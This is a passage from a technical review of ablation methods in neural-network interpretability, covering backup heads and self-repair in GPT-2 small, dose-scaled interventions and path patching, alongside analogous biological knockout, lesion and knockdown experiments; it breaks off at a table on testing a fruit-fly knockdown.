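To test the method, the researchers gave it the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. The table shows how often a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head (the ROC-AUC), where guessing would give 50%:

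| Heads ranked by | Backup ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Damage from removing each head from the intact model | 60.3% |
| Best gradient estimate in the intact model | 66.5% |
| Size of each head's effect after removing the name movers | 75.8% |
| Growth in that effect (the method's score) | 94.1% |
| Growth in the head's direct effect on the answer | 97.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since measuring only the damaged model gives a much worse ranking. The measurement in the last row does slightly better than the method, but it requires knowing the correct answer. Its advantage is not surprising, because it resembles the measurement Wang and colleagues used to identify the backups.

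Removing other sets of three heads that do similar damage does not make the backups stand out. When S was drawn from the 16 sets that matched the damage most closely, out of 5,000 random sets, a backup ranked higher only about 40% of the time. Normalization does not explain the backups' high ranking either, since fixing the normalization factors at their intact values improved the ranking to 98.3%.

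A ranking can be good overall and still have many mistakes near the top. Only four of the method's top eight heads were documented backups. The other four may be undocumented backups, or they may have become more important for another reason.

After removing the name movers, the researchers also froze the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, as they had done with the documented backups. The score fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for those backups and 0.27 for random heads. This is good evidence that some of the selected heads were repairing the damage.

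However, freezing heads can cause a loss even when they are not known backups. Freezing the heads ranked highest by the best gradient estimate from the intact model caused a larger loss, 1.36, although none was a documented backup. This may be because suppressing heads also help when they stop opposing the answer, and freezing them prevents this. Freezing the top eight heads ranked by growth in direct effect, which often included the suppressing head 10.7, caused a loss of 1.62.

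In the intact model, ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers worked surprisingly well, placing a backup above a non-backup 93% of the time. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only scores that consider each component by itself. Researchers may therefore be able to find candidate backups without ablating anything, then use ablation to test them.

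### Limits of the conditional search

The method tests what compensates for the loss of particular components, so the experimenter has to specify the main components first. The ranking was as good with only one name mover in S as with all three. Adding heads from outside the circuit made the ranking worse. With four of these added to the three name movers, a backup ranked higher only 74% of the time.

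The evidence beyond the name movers is also much weaker. The researchers applied the method to four kinds of head in GPT-2 small and compared its ranking of candidates with how much repair each one did in a freezing test. The average rank correlation was only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, but only 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests, so the signal is probably real, but the ranking would be a poor basis for deciding which heads repair what.

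In eight other models, the researchers removed four induction heads and then ten more heads selected by the conditional search. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, and on average it did 6.7 times as much. But a gradient method that used only the intact models did about as well, averaging 6.9 times as much damage as the random removals. The conditional search was much better at finding the backups in the IOI circuit, but we do not yet know how often other circuits resemble that one.

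### More than the sum, or less

Redundancy can be stronger in a small model with few components. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tests whether gradients identify important components. A gradient estimates how much the model's error would change if its weights changed slightly. Ye trained transformers with 4 layers of 4 heads to sort lists of numbers, and tested them on lists longer than any in training. Ablating a single component with a large gradient lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.1 percentage points.

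Ablating these components together lowered accuracy by 43.8 points. In one of the ten models, the separate ablations slightly raised accuracy on average, but the joint ablation lowered it from 73% to zero. Ye calls the components "bloats" because their gradients seem to overstate their importance. But the joint result suggests that the gradients were partly right, and that single ablations understated the group's importance.

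Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure uses the average damage from removing *one* head as the prediction. The usual prediction is the sum of the damage from removing each head separately. There were about 3.5 such heads per model, so if Ye removed all of them together, the sum would be roughly 11 points and the joint damage about four times as much. Ye also counted a sorted list as correct only if every number was right, and such a strict measure can make effects that add in logits look like an interaction.

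Other researchers have found that removing components together has a *smaller* effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined an example from the company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Yavuz asked whether such a group is a unit or whether removing part of it would have been enough.

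In the second of two studies, Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step leads to Simba and the second to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then preferred the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

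Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Changing the answer to the Lion King question required removing at least 4 neurons in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. For some other questions, removing one neuron was enough. For 17 of the 28 questions, removing either of two subsets with no neurons in common changed the answer.

Simple addition can produce these alternatives, which resemble backups, even if no neuron compensates for another. Suppose that the correct answer leads by 2 logits and that each of four neurons shifts the balance by 1.2. Any two of them together can change the answer, so two separate pairs can each do it. Yavuz's results fit this explanation fairly well. Separate subsets appeared in 13 of 15 cases where the model's lead was below 4 logits, and in 4 of 13 where it was above. However, Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data.

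Effects within the groups were nearly additive. The sum of the neurons' separate effects, scaled down by about a fifth, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and strong interactions between pairs were rare. But the selection favoured neurons with strong effects when removed alone, so it could easily have missed silent backups, as Yavuz acknowledges.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found a larger shortfall in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov removed sets of three of the extracted features described earlier and measured the effects on features in a later layer. Removing two features together had about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had about 59%. The joint effect was greater than the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements.

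Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed. Ye and *Conditional Co-Ablation* use "redundancy" for the opposite result, a joint effect *greater* than the sum of the separate effects. Their usage fits backups better, since removing both a component and its backup should do much more damage than the two separate removals added together.

A joint effect may fall below the sum because the features carry overlapping information, because they are successive steps in the same process, or because the later response levels off. If each feature has an effect of 1 alone, Kendiukhov's ratios imply total effects of about 1, 1.48 and 1.77 for one, two and three features. Each removal adds less than the one before, as we would expect if the response levels off. One of the eight sets mixed features from two biological processes, and its ratio was 56%, close to the average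 for sets from a single process. With only one such set, we cannot tell whether sharing a process makes a difference.

### The cost of testing combinations

Yavuz could test every subset only because the groups were so small. Each additional component doubles the number of subsets, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have more than 10⁴³. Even limiting the search to small combinations does not help for long:

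| | Number | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 |
| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | about 178 million |
| Features in one layer of Geneformer | 4,065 | about 8.3 million | about 11 billion |

Kendiukhov needed 17.7 hours in total to remove those 4,065 features one at a time, using only 20 cells. At the same rate, testing every pair would take about four years, and testing every triple would take more than 5,000 years.

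Most combinations would probably show nothing interesting. In *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, Towlson and Barabási (2019) removed neurons from a worm's wiring diagram of 279 neurons and estimated how many muscles the worm could still control independently. Biologists had already found that real worms can still move backwards after losing either of two classes of neuron, AVA or AVD, but not after losing both. Of 38,781 pairs of neurons, Towlson and Barabási identified only 57 in which each neuron was dispensable but the pair was not. They found 46 such triples among more than 3.5 million. These are predictions from a diagram, so real worms may differ.

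The conditional search avoids most of this computation because it combines each head with only one chosen set. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it needs 284 model evaluations over the test prompts. Testing each head with each name mover separately would take about twice as many and would still miss three-way interactions. In Llama-3.1-8B, scoring all 1,024 heads took six minutes on one GPU.

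Gradients can further reduce the compute this search needs. The basic method, attribution patching, multiplies a component's activation by the gradient of the answer's score, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of removing every component. The estimate is based on small changes around the intact state, so it is zero for a silent backup. It can also be too low for a main component if later layers respond by cancelling its effect.

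AtP* is a refinement that addresses this cancellation. It repeats the calculation once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution to the gradient, and averages the sizes of the results. If one layer would have cancelled the component's effect, the effect can still appear when that layer is blocked. GIM also adjusts the gradient calculation for interactions.

In the intact model, the gradient method AtP* ranked a backup higher only 66.5% of the time. When the researchers ran it before and after removing the name movers and subtracted the results, this rose to 93.8%, almost the same as the full conditional search. An estimate that takes little compute can therefore work well if the experimenter compares the model before and after the removal. Unlike the full search, the estimate requires knowing the correct answer.

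### Why joint damage does not prove a shared function

Removing two components together can do more damage than removing them separately, even if neither is a backup for the other. One reason is that a single process may tolerate one weakness but not two. Geneticists cannot simply delete essential genes, so Costanzo and colleagues used mutations that only impaired them. Among pairs of genes for parts of the same essential protein complex, 63% had negative interactions. Both mutations weakened the same complex, and the cell needed both parts, so neither part was a backup for the other.

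The damage may also spread to functions that neither component performs. Kuzmin and colleagues studied yeast without *MDY2* and *MTC1*, two genes that seem to help move proteins around the cell. Losing a third gene often made this double mutant unexpectedly sick, and several of the genes that had this effect are involved in copying and repairing DNA. The double mutant was also sensitive to a drug that interferes with DNA copying. Kuzmin and colleagues suspect that the faulty transport disrupted other processes, which then affected the DNA.

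The heads whose removal alongside the name movers does the most damage are not necessarily backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name 71% of the time without the name movers and the eight documented backups. When the researchers instead removed the name movers and the eight heads that AtP* ranked highest in the intact model, this fell to 18%. None of those eight was a documented backup, and removing them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text much more than removing the backups did.

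A stricter test is whether removing the suspected backups has the same effect on each prompt as removing the known ones. The conditional search did only modestly well on this test. Removing the heads it selected gave scores that differed from those with the known backups removed by an average of 0.99 logits, compared with 1.24 for removing random heads.

Costanzo and colleagues got better evidence of shared function by comparing genes' whole patterns of interactions. Two genes that work in the same pathway tend to interact with the same partners, whether or not they interact with each other. The researchers noticed that an unstudied gene, which they named *IPA1*, had a pattern like those of genes that help cut and finish the ends of RNA. They found that its protein binds to two proteins in this process, and that yeast with a faulty *IPA1* often cuts RNA in the wrong place.

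Researchers can also check what a suspected backup does in the intact model. On average, the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small give 19% of their attention to the correct name, compared with 3% for other heads. This supports the view that many of the backups do much the same job as the name movers, but it doesn't apply to the two that attend mainly to the wrong name.

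## Partial and conditional interventions

An experimenter who suspects compensation can remove only some of a component, remove it for a limited time, or remove it in only some places. "Conditional knockdown" can refer to any of these, but each tests something different. Varying the amount shows how the damage grows with the loss, varying the timing shows whether the rest of the system adjusts, and varying the place shows where the component matters.

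| | In organisms | In networks |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | CRISPR interference | Moving a component's signal part of the way to another value |
| Time | Degrons and drug-controlled knockouts | Ablating during one run, or throughout training |
| Place | Tissue-specific knockouts | Limiting an ablation to certain tokens, inputs or connections |

### The biological tools

CRISPR interference uses a disabled form of the gene-editing protein Cas9 that binds a chosen stretch of DNA without cutting it. When it binds at the start of a gene, it obstructs the copying of that gene into RNA. Guide RNAs that match the DNA imperfectly give a weaker block, so researchers can compare several levels of the same gene's product. Because the cell makes less RNA rather than faulty RNA, there is little RNA decay to trigger transcriptional adaptation. Feedback can still respond to the shortage of protein, and the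 block may affect a neighbouring gene that shares the same control region.

For a tissue-specific knockout, researchers breed mice in which short marker sequences flank an essential piece of the gene. An enzyme called Cre cuts out the sequence between the markers, and the mice make Cre only in the chosen tissue. If only the liver loses the gene, a liver defect cannot be a side effect of losing the gene in the brain. Some versions of Cre work only when a drug is present, so researchers can wait until the animal is an adult. Waiting rules out compensation during development, such as that seen in cells from mice that had always lacked *Rb1*. It doesn't rule out transcriptional adaptation, because the cut gene may still produce faulty RNA. Protein that the cell has already made may also last for days.

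A degron is a tag that marks a protein for destruction. Researchers add the tag to the protein's gene, then use a drug to connect the tagged protein to the cell's disposal machinery. The protein can disappear within minutes or hours, before most changes in gene activity could compensate for its loss, and its RNA stays intact. If the researchers wash out the drug, the protein returns. A degron cannot rule out immediate compensation, such as a related enzyme already present doing more work. The tag may also weaken the protein before anyone adds the drug.

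### Putting every ablation on one scale

Removing half of a component's signal in a network could mean moving it halfway toward zero, toward its average or toward its value on some other input. Ahmad and colleagues chose the last. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false statement about the same subject, and measured every intervention against the difference between the two.

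Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the contrasting one. Let m be the midpoint, 3, and D the contrasting value minus the clean one, −4. If the experimenter sets the activation to v, then

dose = 2(m − v)/D

The intact value of 5 has a dose of +1, the midpoint a dose of 0, and the contrasting value a dose of −1, so a lower dose means a larger intervention. Zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(−4) = −1.5, which is past the contrasting value. Zero ablation therefore more than reverses the neuron's signal about the statement, instead of removing it as intended.

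The same replacement can be a very different dose on another pair of prompts. In the last column of this invented example, the neuron's activations are almost the same on both prompts:

| Value inserted | Dose if clean is 5 and contrast is 1 | Dose if clean is 3.2 and contrast is 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting value | −1 | −1 |
| Average of 2 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Zero | −1.5 | −15 |

In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Resample ablation had roughly even odds of changing almost nothing, when the replacement came from the same kind of statement, or reversing the signal, when it came from the opposite kind. In GPT-2 small, the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of prompt pairs for name mover 9.9 and on 40% for name mover 9.6.

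A fixed replacement also affects the two prompts in opposite ways. On the contrasting prompt, the neuron's natural value is 1 and the opposite value is 5, so zeroing it gives a dose of +1.5, which exaggerates its signal. Because the neuron is now zero on both prompts, its value no longer distinguishes them for later components. To reverse the signal across the pair, the experimenter has to swap the neuron's values between the two prompts.

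### How later components respond to the dose

In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues set the one or two neurons that carried about half of each model's judgement to a series of doses from +1 to −7. At each dose, they tested later components one at a time by replacing the component's activation with its activation on the partner prompt, where they had set the same neurons to the mirror-image dose. A fall in the correct answer's lead meant that the component had been supporting that answer, and a rise meant that it had been opposing it.

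Between +1 and −1, most components' contributions stayed close to a straight line:

contribution = own + slope × dose

Here "own" is what the component contributes at dose 0, when the core neurons carry no information about whether the statement is true. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope relays.

For example, one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has its own contribution of −1.78 logits and a slope of −1.16 for true statements. The line therefore predicts −2.94 in the intact model and −0.62 when the signal is fully reversed, close to the measured values of −2.86 and −0.50. The neuron pushes against the correct answer throughout this range, but less strongly as the signal is reversed, which offsets part of the loss. The line fails outside this range. At a dose of −3 it predicts +1.7, but the measured contribution was +2.9, and it then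 levelled off near +4.

Of the 81 components, 68 responded to the signal, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Ahmad and colleagues counted a component as responding if its slope was clearly different from zero, which does not establish that its response was linear. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

The straight lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in responses at two intermediate doses, depending on the model. This is only weak evidence that the responses were linear, because any smooth curve would have done fairly well between doses that the researchers had already measured. Joining the neighbouring measurements gave squared errors about a quarter as large as the lines did, and fitting a curve gave errors about a sixth as large. The response is gradual and nearly, but not exactly, linear.

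If the coupling exists before any ablation, it should be visible in the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which a core neuron writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later component reads. Components with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Alignment did not predict whether a component was a counterweight or a relay. It also correlated about as strongly with a component's contribution in the intact model as with its slope, so it is not specific evidence about compensation.

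For the IOI task, the researchers used pairs of sentences with the names exchanged and moved name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads were counterweights, including the third name mover, 10.0, and the suppressing head 10.7. The slope for 10.7 was seven times as steep as the next steepest. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded. The response of the other suppressing head, 11.10, was curved, but it became almost straight when the researchers moved 10.7 together with the name movers. Evidently, much of the name movers' influence on 11.10 passed through 10.7.

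### Released or recruited?

Ahmad and colleagues' view that ablation only releases existing opposition fits the Qwen neuron and head 10.7 well, because both oppose the correct answer in the intact model. It fits backup heads less well, because a component's contribution can change linearly with dose and still be zero in the intact model. For example, a component with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 at full reversal. Most researchers would call this component a dormant backup, even though it follows the linear law exactly.

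The disagreement is therefore partly about words, because a component can have a fixed coupling to the name movers and still not affect the answer until those heads fail.

The linear response is still evidence against a head switching on abruptly, but the fits use averages over hundreds of prompt pairs. If a head switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt, its average contribution could still rise smoothly. Measurements on individual prompts would be a better test.

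Heads 10.1 and 10.6, which hardly responded, are also hard to interpret. Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 free to respond, so a backup that activates only when all three name movers fail would have shown little response. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three, the effect of 10.1 barely changed, which suggests that it does not respond to the name movers, but the effect of 10.6 grew by 0.10 logits. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and activates only under ablation.

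They saw a related effect in Mistral-7B, which has two core neurons. At small doses, moving both neurons together produced a larger response in the later components than the sum of the responses to moving each one alone. They attribute this to the other core neuron still carrying the signal when only one moves. Weakening only one of several components that share a signal can therefore understate how much the rest of the model would compensate.

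A smaller intervention does not remove the problem of interactions either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six IOI heads in steps from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. Moving a head half as far should therefore halve the interaction, but if it also halves the head's measured effect, the interaction distorts the result by the same percentage.

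The evidence supports the linear law well within the range tested, but most of it comes from the true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components because their outputs raise or lower tokens such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about other components. The IOI test covered only ten heads in one small model.

### When sudden silencing overstates a part's role

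A fast intervention leaves little time for compensation, but it can still be misleading. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that it can make a part look more important than it is.

Researchers studied Nif, a small area in the brain of the zebra finch that sends signals to HVC, an area essential for song. When they permanently destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days later and sounded much as they had before. In five other birds, they instead injected Nif with a drug that silences neurons. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as those of very young birds. Injecting the drug just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

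Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC, to see what happened in the two days after a lesion. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of the targeted Nif, HVC activity fell sharply, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity pattern recovered by the third. HVC's activity changed more when the damage to Nif was greater, so the electric current used for the lesion probably did not cause the change.

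Each bird's individual song returned without practice, so the information needed for it must have survived outside Nif. Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC neurons had come to rely on Nif's input to reach their firing threshold, and that they gradually became easier to excite after losing it. In a simulation based on this idea, songs first became slower and stopped early, then recovered, as the real songs did. Other mechanisms could also have produced this pattern.

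The researchers found a similar contrast in rats trained to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with the drug severely disrupted the movement, but rats tested five to ten days after a permanent lesion could still perform it. One rat went through both procedures and showed the same contrast. Even a twentieth of a second of stimulation interfered with the task, although it caused no visible movement when the rat was at rest.

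Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" for a behaviour if other areas need its activity to work but don't need any information from it. An "instructive" area supplies information or a computation that the behaviour requires. Suddenly silencing either kind of area can disrupt the behaviour. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes that deficits are often worst soon after an inactivation, and that some researchers treat recovery from a permanent lesion as a hallmark of a permissive area.

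But recovery can also mean that a backup has taken over. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. An animal that permanently loses either area has only temporary difficulty, but one that loses both has lasting difficulty. Recovery after a single lesion would look the same whether the area was permissive or had a backup, so researchers need the double lesion to distinguish the two cases.

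Behaviour can return to normal even when the circuit has not. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult finches. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days before recovering, and some HVC activity was still abnormal afterwards.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the finch experiments with self-repair in language models. In both cases, the result of an intervention depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on the part that was changed. They therefore distinguish showing that a component is causally relevant from showing what role it plays. To show its role, a researcher has to predict where and when an effect should appear and which quantities should stay the same.

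In a 2016 experiment, Li and colleagues briefly silenced neurons in a frontal brain area of mice that were waiting to make a movement. During the wait, neurons on both sides of this area are active in a way that predicts the movement. When the researchers silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Each side could evidently restore the other, which a permanent lesion of one side would not have revealed.

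Ablation in a frozen network is always sudden because the weights cannot adjust as the finches' neurons did. If later components rely on a head only to keep their inputs in a normal range, they will fail every time an experimenter removes it. Training the network without the head is the nearest equivalent to letting it adjust to the loss.

### Holding parts fixed throughout training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on small transformers both throughout training and after it. The models had two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each input contained two labeled images, then a third image of the same kind as one of them. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the model could not memorize them and had to copy the right one, as an induction head does.

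All eight heads in the second layer of the trained model behaved to some extent like induction heads, and together they answered correctly 99.99% of the time. Removing any one head except the strongest, head 3, made almost no difference. Removing head 3 left accuracy at about 98%, as did removing the other seven together. Singh and colleagues call single-head ablations potentially misleading for this reason. The cause here was redundancy, since there were no later heads to compensate for a removed one.

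They then trained new models from the same starting weights, with only one second-layer head active from the beginning. Each of the eight heads learned the task almost perfectly on its own, though more slowly. Ablating a head after training measures how much the finished model relies on it. Ablating it from the start tests whether the model could have learned the task without it. This is more like an ordinary gene knockout, in which the animal develops without the gene.

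Singh and colleagues wanted to know why induction heads form so suddenly. For a long time the models guessed between the two labels in their input, and then the error dropped abruptly. To study this, the researchers also used the opposite of ablation, which they call clamping. They supplied the correct output of one part of the process from the start of training and observed how the model learned the rest.

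A simple model illustrates one possible reason. Suppose success depends on the product of three quantities, a, b and c, that all start small. The rate at which a improves is proportional to b × c. If b and c are each 0.1, a improves at a hundredth of the speed it would if both were 1. All three improve slowly until they are large enough to speed one another up. If an experimenter holds b and c at their final values, a improves smoothly from the start.

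The transformers behaved similarly. Doing the first layer's entire job for the model shortened the sudden drop from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. Supplying everything needed to find the matching image, so that the model only had to learn to copy the label, removed the sudden drop altogether. Singh and colleagues used a series of such experiments to identify three interdependent processes: passing information forward from the previous token, finding the match, and copying the label. Using more kinds of image made the model slower to learn matching, and using more labels made it slower to learn copying.

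Clamping can therefore separate the three processes, which ablation would not distinguish because removing any one of them would make the model fail. But it creates a model that never existed in normal training, in which one part works perfectly while the others have barely begun to form. The evidence also comes from very small models and an artificial task.

### Limiting an ablation to certain tokens or inputs

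A transformer component runs at every token and may do different things at different tokens, so experimenters can replace its output at one token only. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used prompts that ask GPT-2 XL for a fact and replaced MLP outputs only at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Colosseum". An effect there means that the MLP layers had added information about the subject that later attention heads carried to the end of the prompt. The researchers replaced the outputs of three or ten neighbouring layers together, which can reveal an effect the layers share.

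If such a narrow intervention does nothing, the information may have travelled through another token or not yet reached that layer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reduced this risk by testing 14 positions, which covered the target token, the distractors and the repeated text before them. It also checked the method on pairs of examples where the swap should change the answer. The swap worked in the layers where the target's identity was present and failed in the early layers, as expected. Without such a check, a negative result could mean that the method was too weak.

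Biologists face the same trade-off when they silence part of the brain. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* points out that silencing tissue outside the target area can exaggerate the deficit, while leaving some of the target active can preserve the behaviour.

Limiting the inputs matters just as much, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested. For example, head 10.7 lowers the score on IOI sentences, but the same copy suppression is useful in ordinary text. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues had to treat true and false statements separately. When each component had one baseline for both, their lines predicted the intermediate doses in Mistral-7B worse than each component's average would have. With separate baselines, the lines explained 65% of the variance.

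### Intervening on a single path

Path patching changes what one component receives from another and leaves every other connection alone. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. The researchers took replacement values from sentences whose first year ended in 01. To test the direct path from MLP layer 10 to the output, they changed what the output received from that layer but not what the next layer received. Any change in the logits therefore came directly from MLP layer 10, not from later components responding to the change.

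*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the general procedure in terms of a sender, a receiver and a set of frozen components. In practice, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the clean and contrasting prompts and record every component's output.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its contrasting value and the frozen components at their clean values, and record what the receiver now produces.
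3. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back to normal and the receiver set to the output from step 2.

If the experimenter freezes nothing in step 2, the sender's change can reach the receiver through any component between them, so the result no longer measures the effect of a single connection.

Path patching can separate a component's own contribution from the repair it triggers. In the Colosseum example with repair, the head contributes 4 to a gap of 6, and removing it makes later components contribute 3 more. Suppose a single backup head supplies all 3 and reads the first head's output directly. If the experimenter blocks only the direct path from the first head to the output, the gap falls from 6 to 2. Blocking only the path to the backup raises the gap from 6 to 9, because the backup acts as if the first head were missing. Blocking both gives 5, the same as an ordinary ablation.

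Gupta and colleagues tested this second path by hiding the name movers' output from selected backup heads in Pythia and saw no rise in those heads' contributions.

Singh and colleagues used a similar intervention to test how the first-layer heads in their models contributed to accuracy. They removed these heads' direct contributions to the output but left the second layer's computation unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the first layer contributed almost entirely through the second.

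A stricter test checks what information a path carries. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a neuron that might detect the phrase "Nobel Peace" by receiving "Nobel" through an attention head and "Peace" from the current token. An experimenter can replace the first signal with one from a prompt that contains "Nobel" and a different word, and the second with one from a prompt where "Peace" follows a different word. If the neuron still responds normally, each path probably carries only the word attributed to it.

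### What a single path leaves out

A path's effect usually depends on what the other paths are doing. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, illustrate this with a small network that takes two inputs, a and b, and computes

output = a + b − c, where c = a × b

When a and b are both 1, c is 1 and so is the output. Blocking a signal here means replacing it with 0:

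| Blocked | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The direct path from a to the output | 0 |
| The path from a to c | 2 |
| Both paths from a | 1 |

Removing a entirely has no effect, although each of its paths has a large effect. The effect of the path from a to c depends on b. If the experimenter has already blocked the path from b to c, then c is 0 regardless of a, and blocking the path from a to c changes nothing. Blocking the path from a to c therefore raises the output by 1 or 0, and path patching in the intact network measures only the increase of 1.

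Liu and colleagues propose a measure that instead adds up a path's influence as the inputs move gradually from zero to their actual values. In this example, it assigns a contribution of 1 to the direct path from a and −0.5 to the path through c. Each value is also the path's average effect over every combination of the other paths being open or blocked. The contributions of all the paths in a network add up exactly to the change in its output.

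They applied the measure to a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. One neuron was very active on images of a 3 but made little difference to the network's score for "3". Many of the 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score were strong, but the positive and negative ones cancelled out. Ablating the neuron would have suggested that it had little to do with the answer.

Testing every path is feasible only in the smallest networks. A network with 12 layers of 128 neurons each has about 10²⁸ paths for images of this size. Liu and colleagues can find the strongest paths without checking them all, but they tested this on image classifiers and a model of the retina, not on language models.

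Path patching also puts a network into a state that no input could produce, because one component sends its clean output to some readers and its contrasting output to others. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) handles this by giving each reader its own copy of the component. Experimenters cannot make such copies in people or animals. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that statisticians call a variable a "recanting witness" if it lies on both the path of interest and a route around it, and that ordinary experiments cannot isolate the path's effect when there is one. The residual stream creates this situation at every layer of a transformer. Copying makes the path's effect measurable, but the experimenter still has to decide which values the other paths should carry.

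The effect of ablating a component can reverse depending on whether other components are already ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the heads in GPT-2 small into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the 118 outside it, and ablated heads by replacing their outputs with those from sentences containing unrelated names. Ablating the outside heads lowered the correct name's lead by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. The outside heads therefore help the model choose the correct name when the circuit is intact, and push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is ablated.

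## Separating the loss of a component from side effects of the intervention

Limiting an intervention to one token or path disturbs less of the network, but it can still change more than the intended part. These side effects can make an unimportant part look essential.

### Off-target effects of knockdowns

A knockdown reagent binds to a short stretch of its target's RNA. If another gene's RNA contains a similar stretch, the reagent may block that gene too. A high dose may also be toxic. Geneticists call either kind of damage an off-target effect.

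One check is rescue, in which researchers supply the missing product in a form the reagent cannot block, such as RNA without the sequence that a morpholino binds. If the defect disappears, losing the product probably caused it. *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017) recommends repeating a successful rescue with RNA that does not encode a working product, in case the injection itself reduced the defect. It also recommends using several morpholinos against the same gene, or a morpholino and a different method, since two reagents are unlikely to have the same unintended targets.

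Guidelines published in 2008 called for controls and rescue experiments, but even when researchers followed them carefully, morpholinos often caused worse defects than mutations in the same genes.

To distinguish off-target effects from compensation, Stainier and colleagues recommend injecting the morpholino into embryos that already lack the gene, as Rossi and colleagues did with *egfl7*. This test works only if the gene's function is completely absent. If the mutation only weakens the gene, the morpholino can remove the remaining function and cause a defect that is not an off-target effect. Working RNA from the mother can create the same problem, so for some genes the mother must lack the gene too.

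### Testing the *pkm* knockdown

Scanlan and Robin (2024), in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, used this test on *pkm*, a fruit fly gene of unknown function. Flies with mutations that should completely disable *pkm* developed normally. But when the researchers knocked the gene down by RNA interference, many flies died before adulthood, and some adults fell into their food and drowned.

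Much of the usual evidence supported the knockdown result. The researchers used three RNA interference constructs, which targeted more than one part of the gene's RNA. None did detectable damage at 25°C, but all three did at 29°C with an added gene that strengthens RNA interference, so stronger knockdown did more damage. But some flies also drowned when the researchers knocked down a related gene, *Wall*, whose mutants were healthy too. Strong RNA interference may have caused the drowning whichever gene it targeted.

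Scanlan and Robin then used one of the constructs in flies with a *pkm* mutation. The two explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Knockdown in normal flies | Knockdown in flies without *pkm* |
|---|---|---|
| The mutants compensate | Harmful | Harmless |
| The knockdown has off-target effects | Harmful | Equally harmful |

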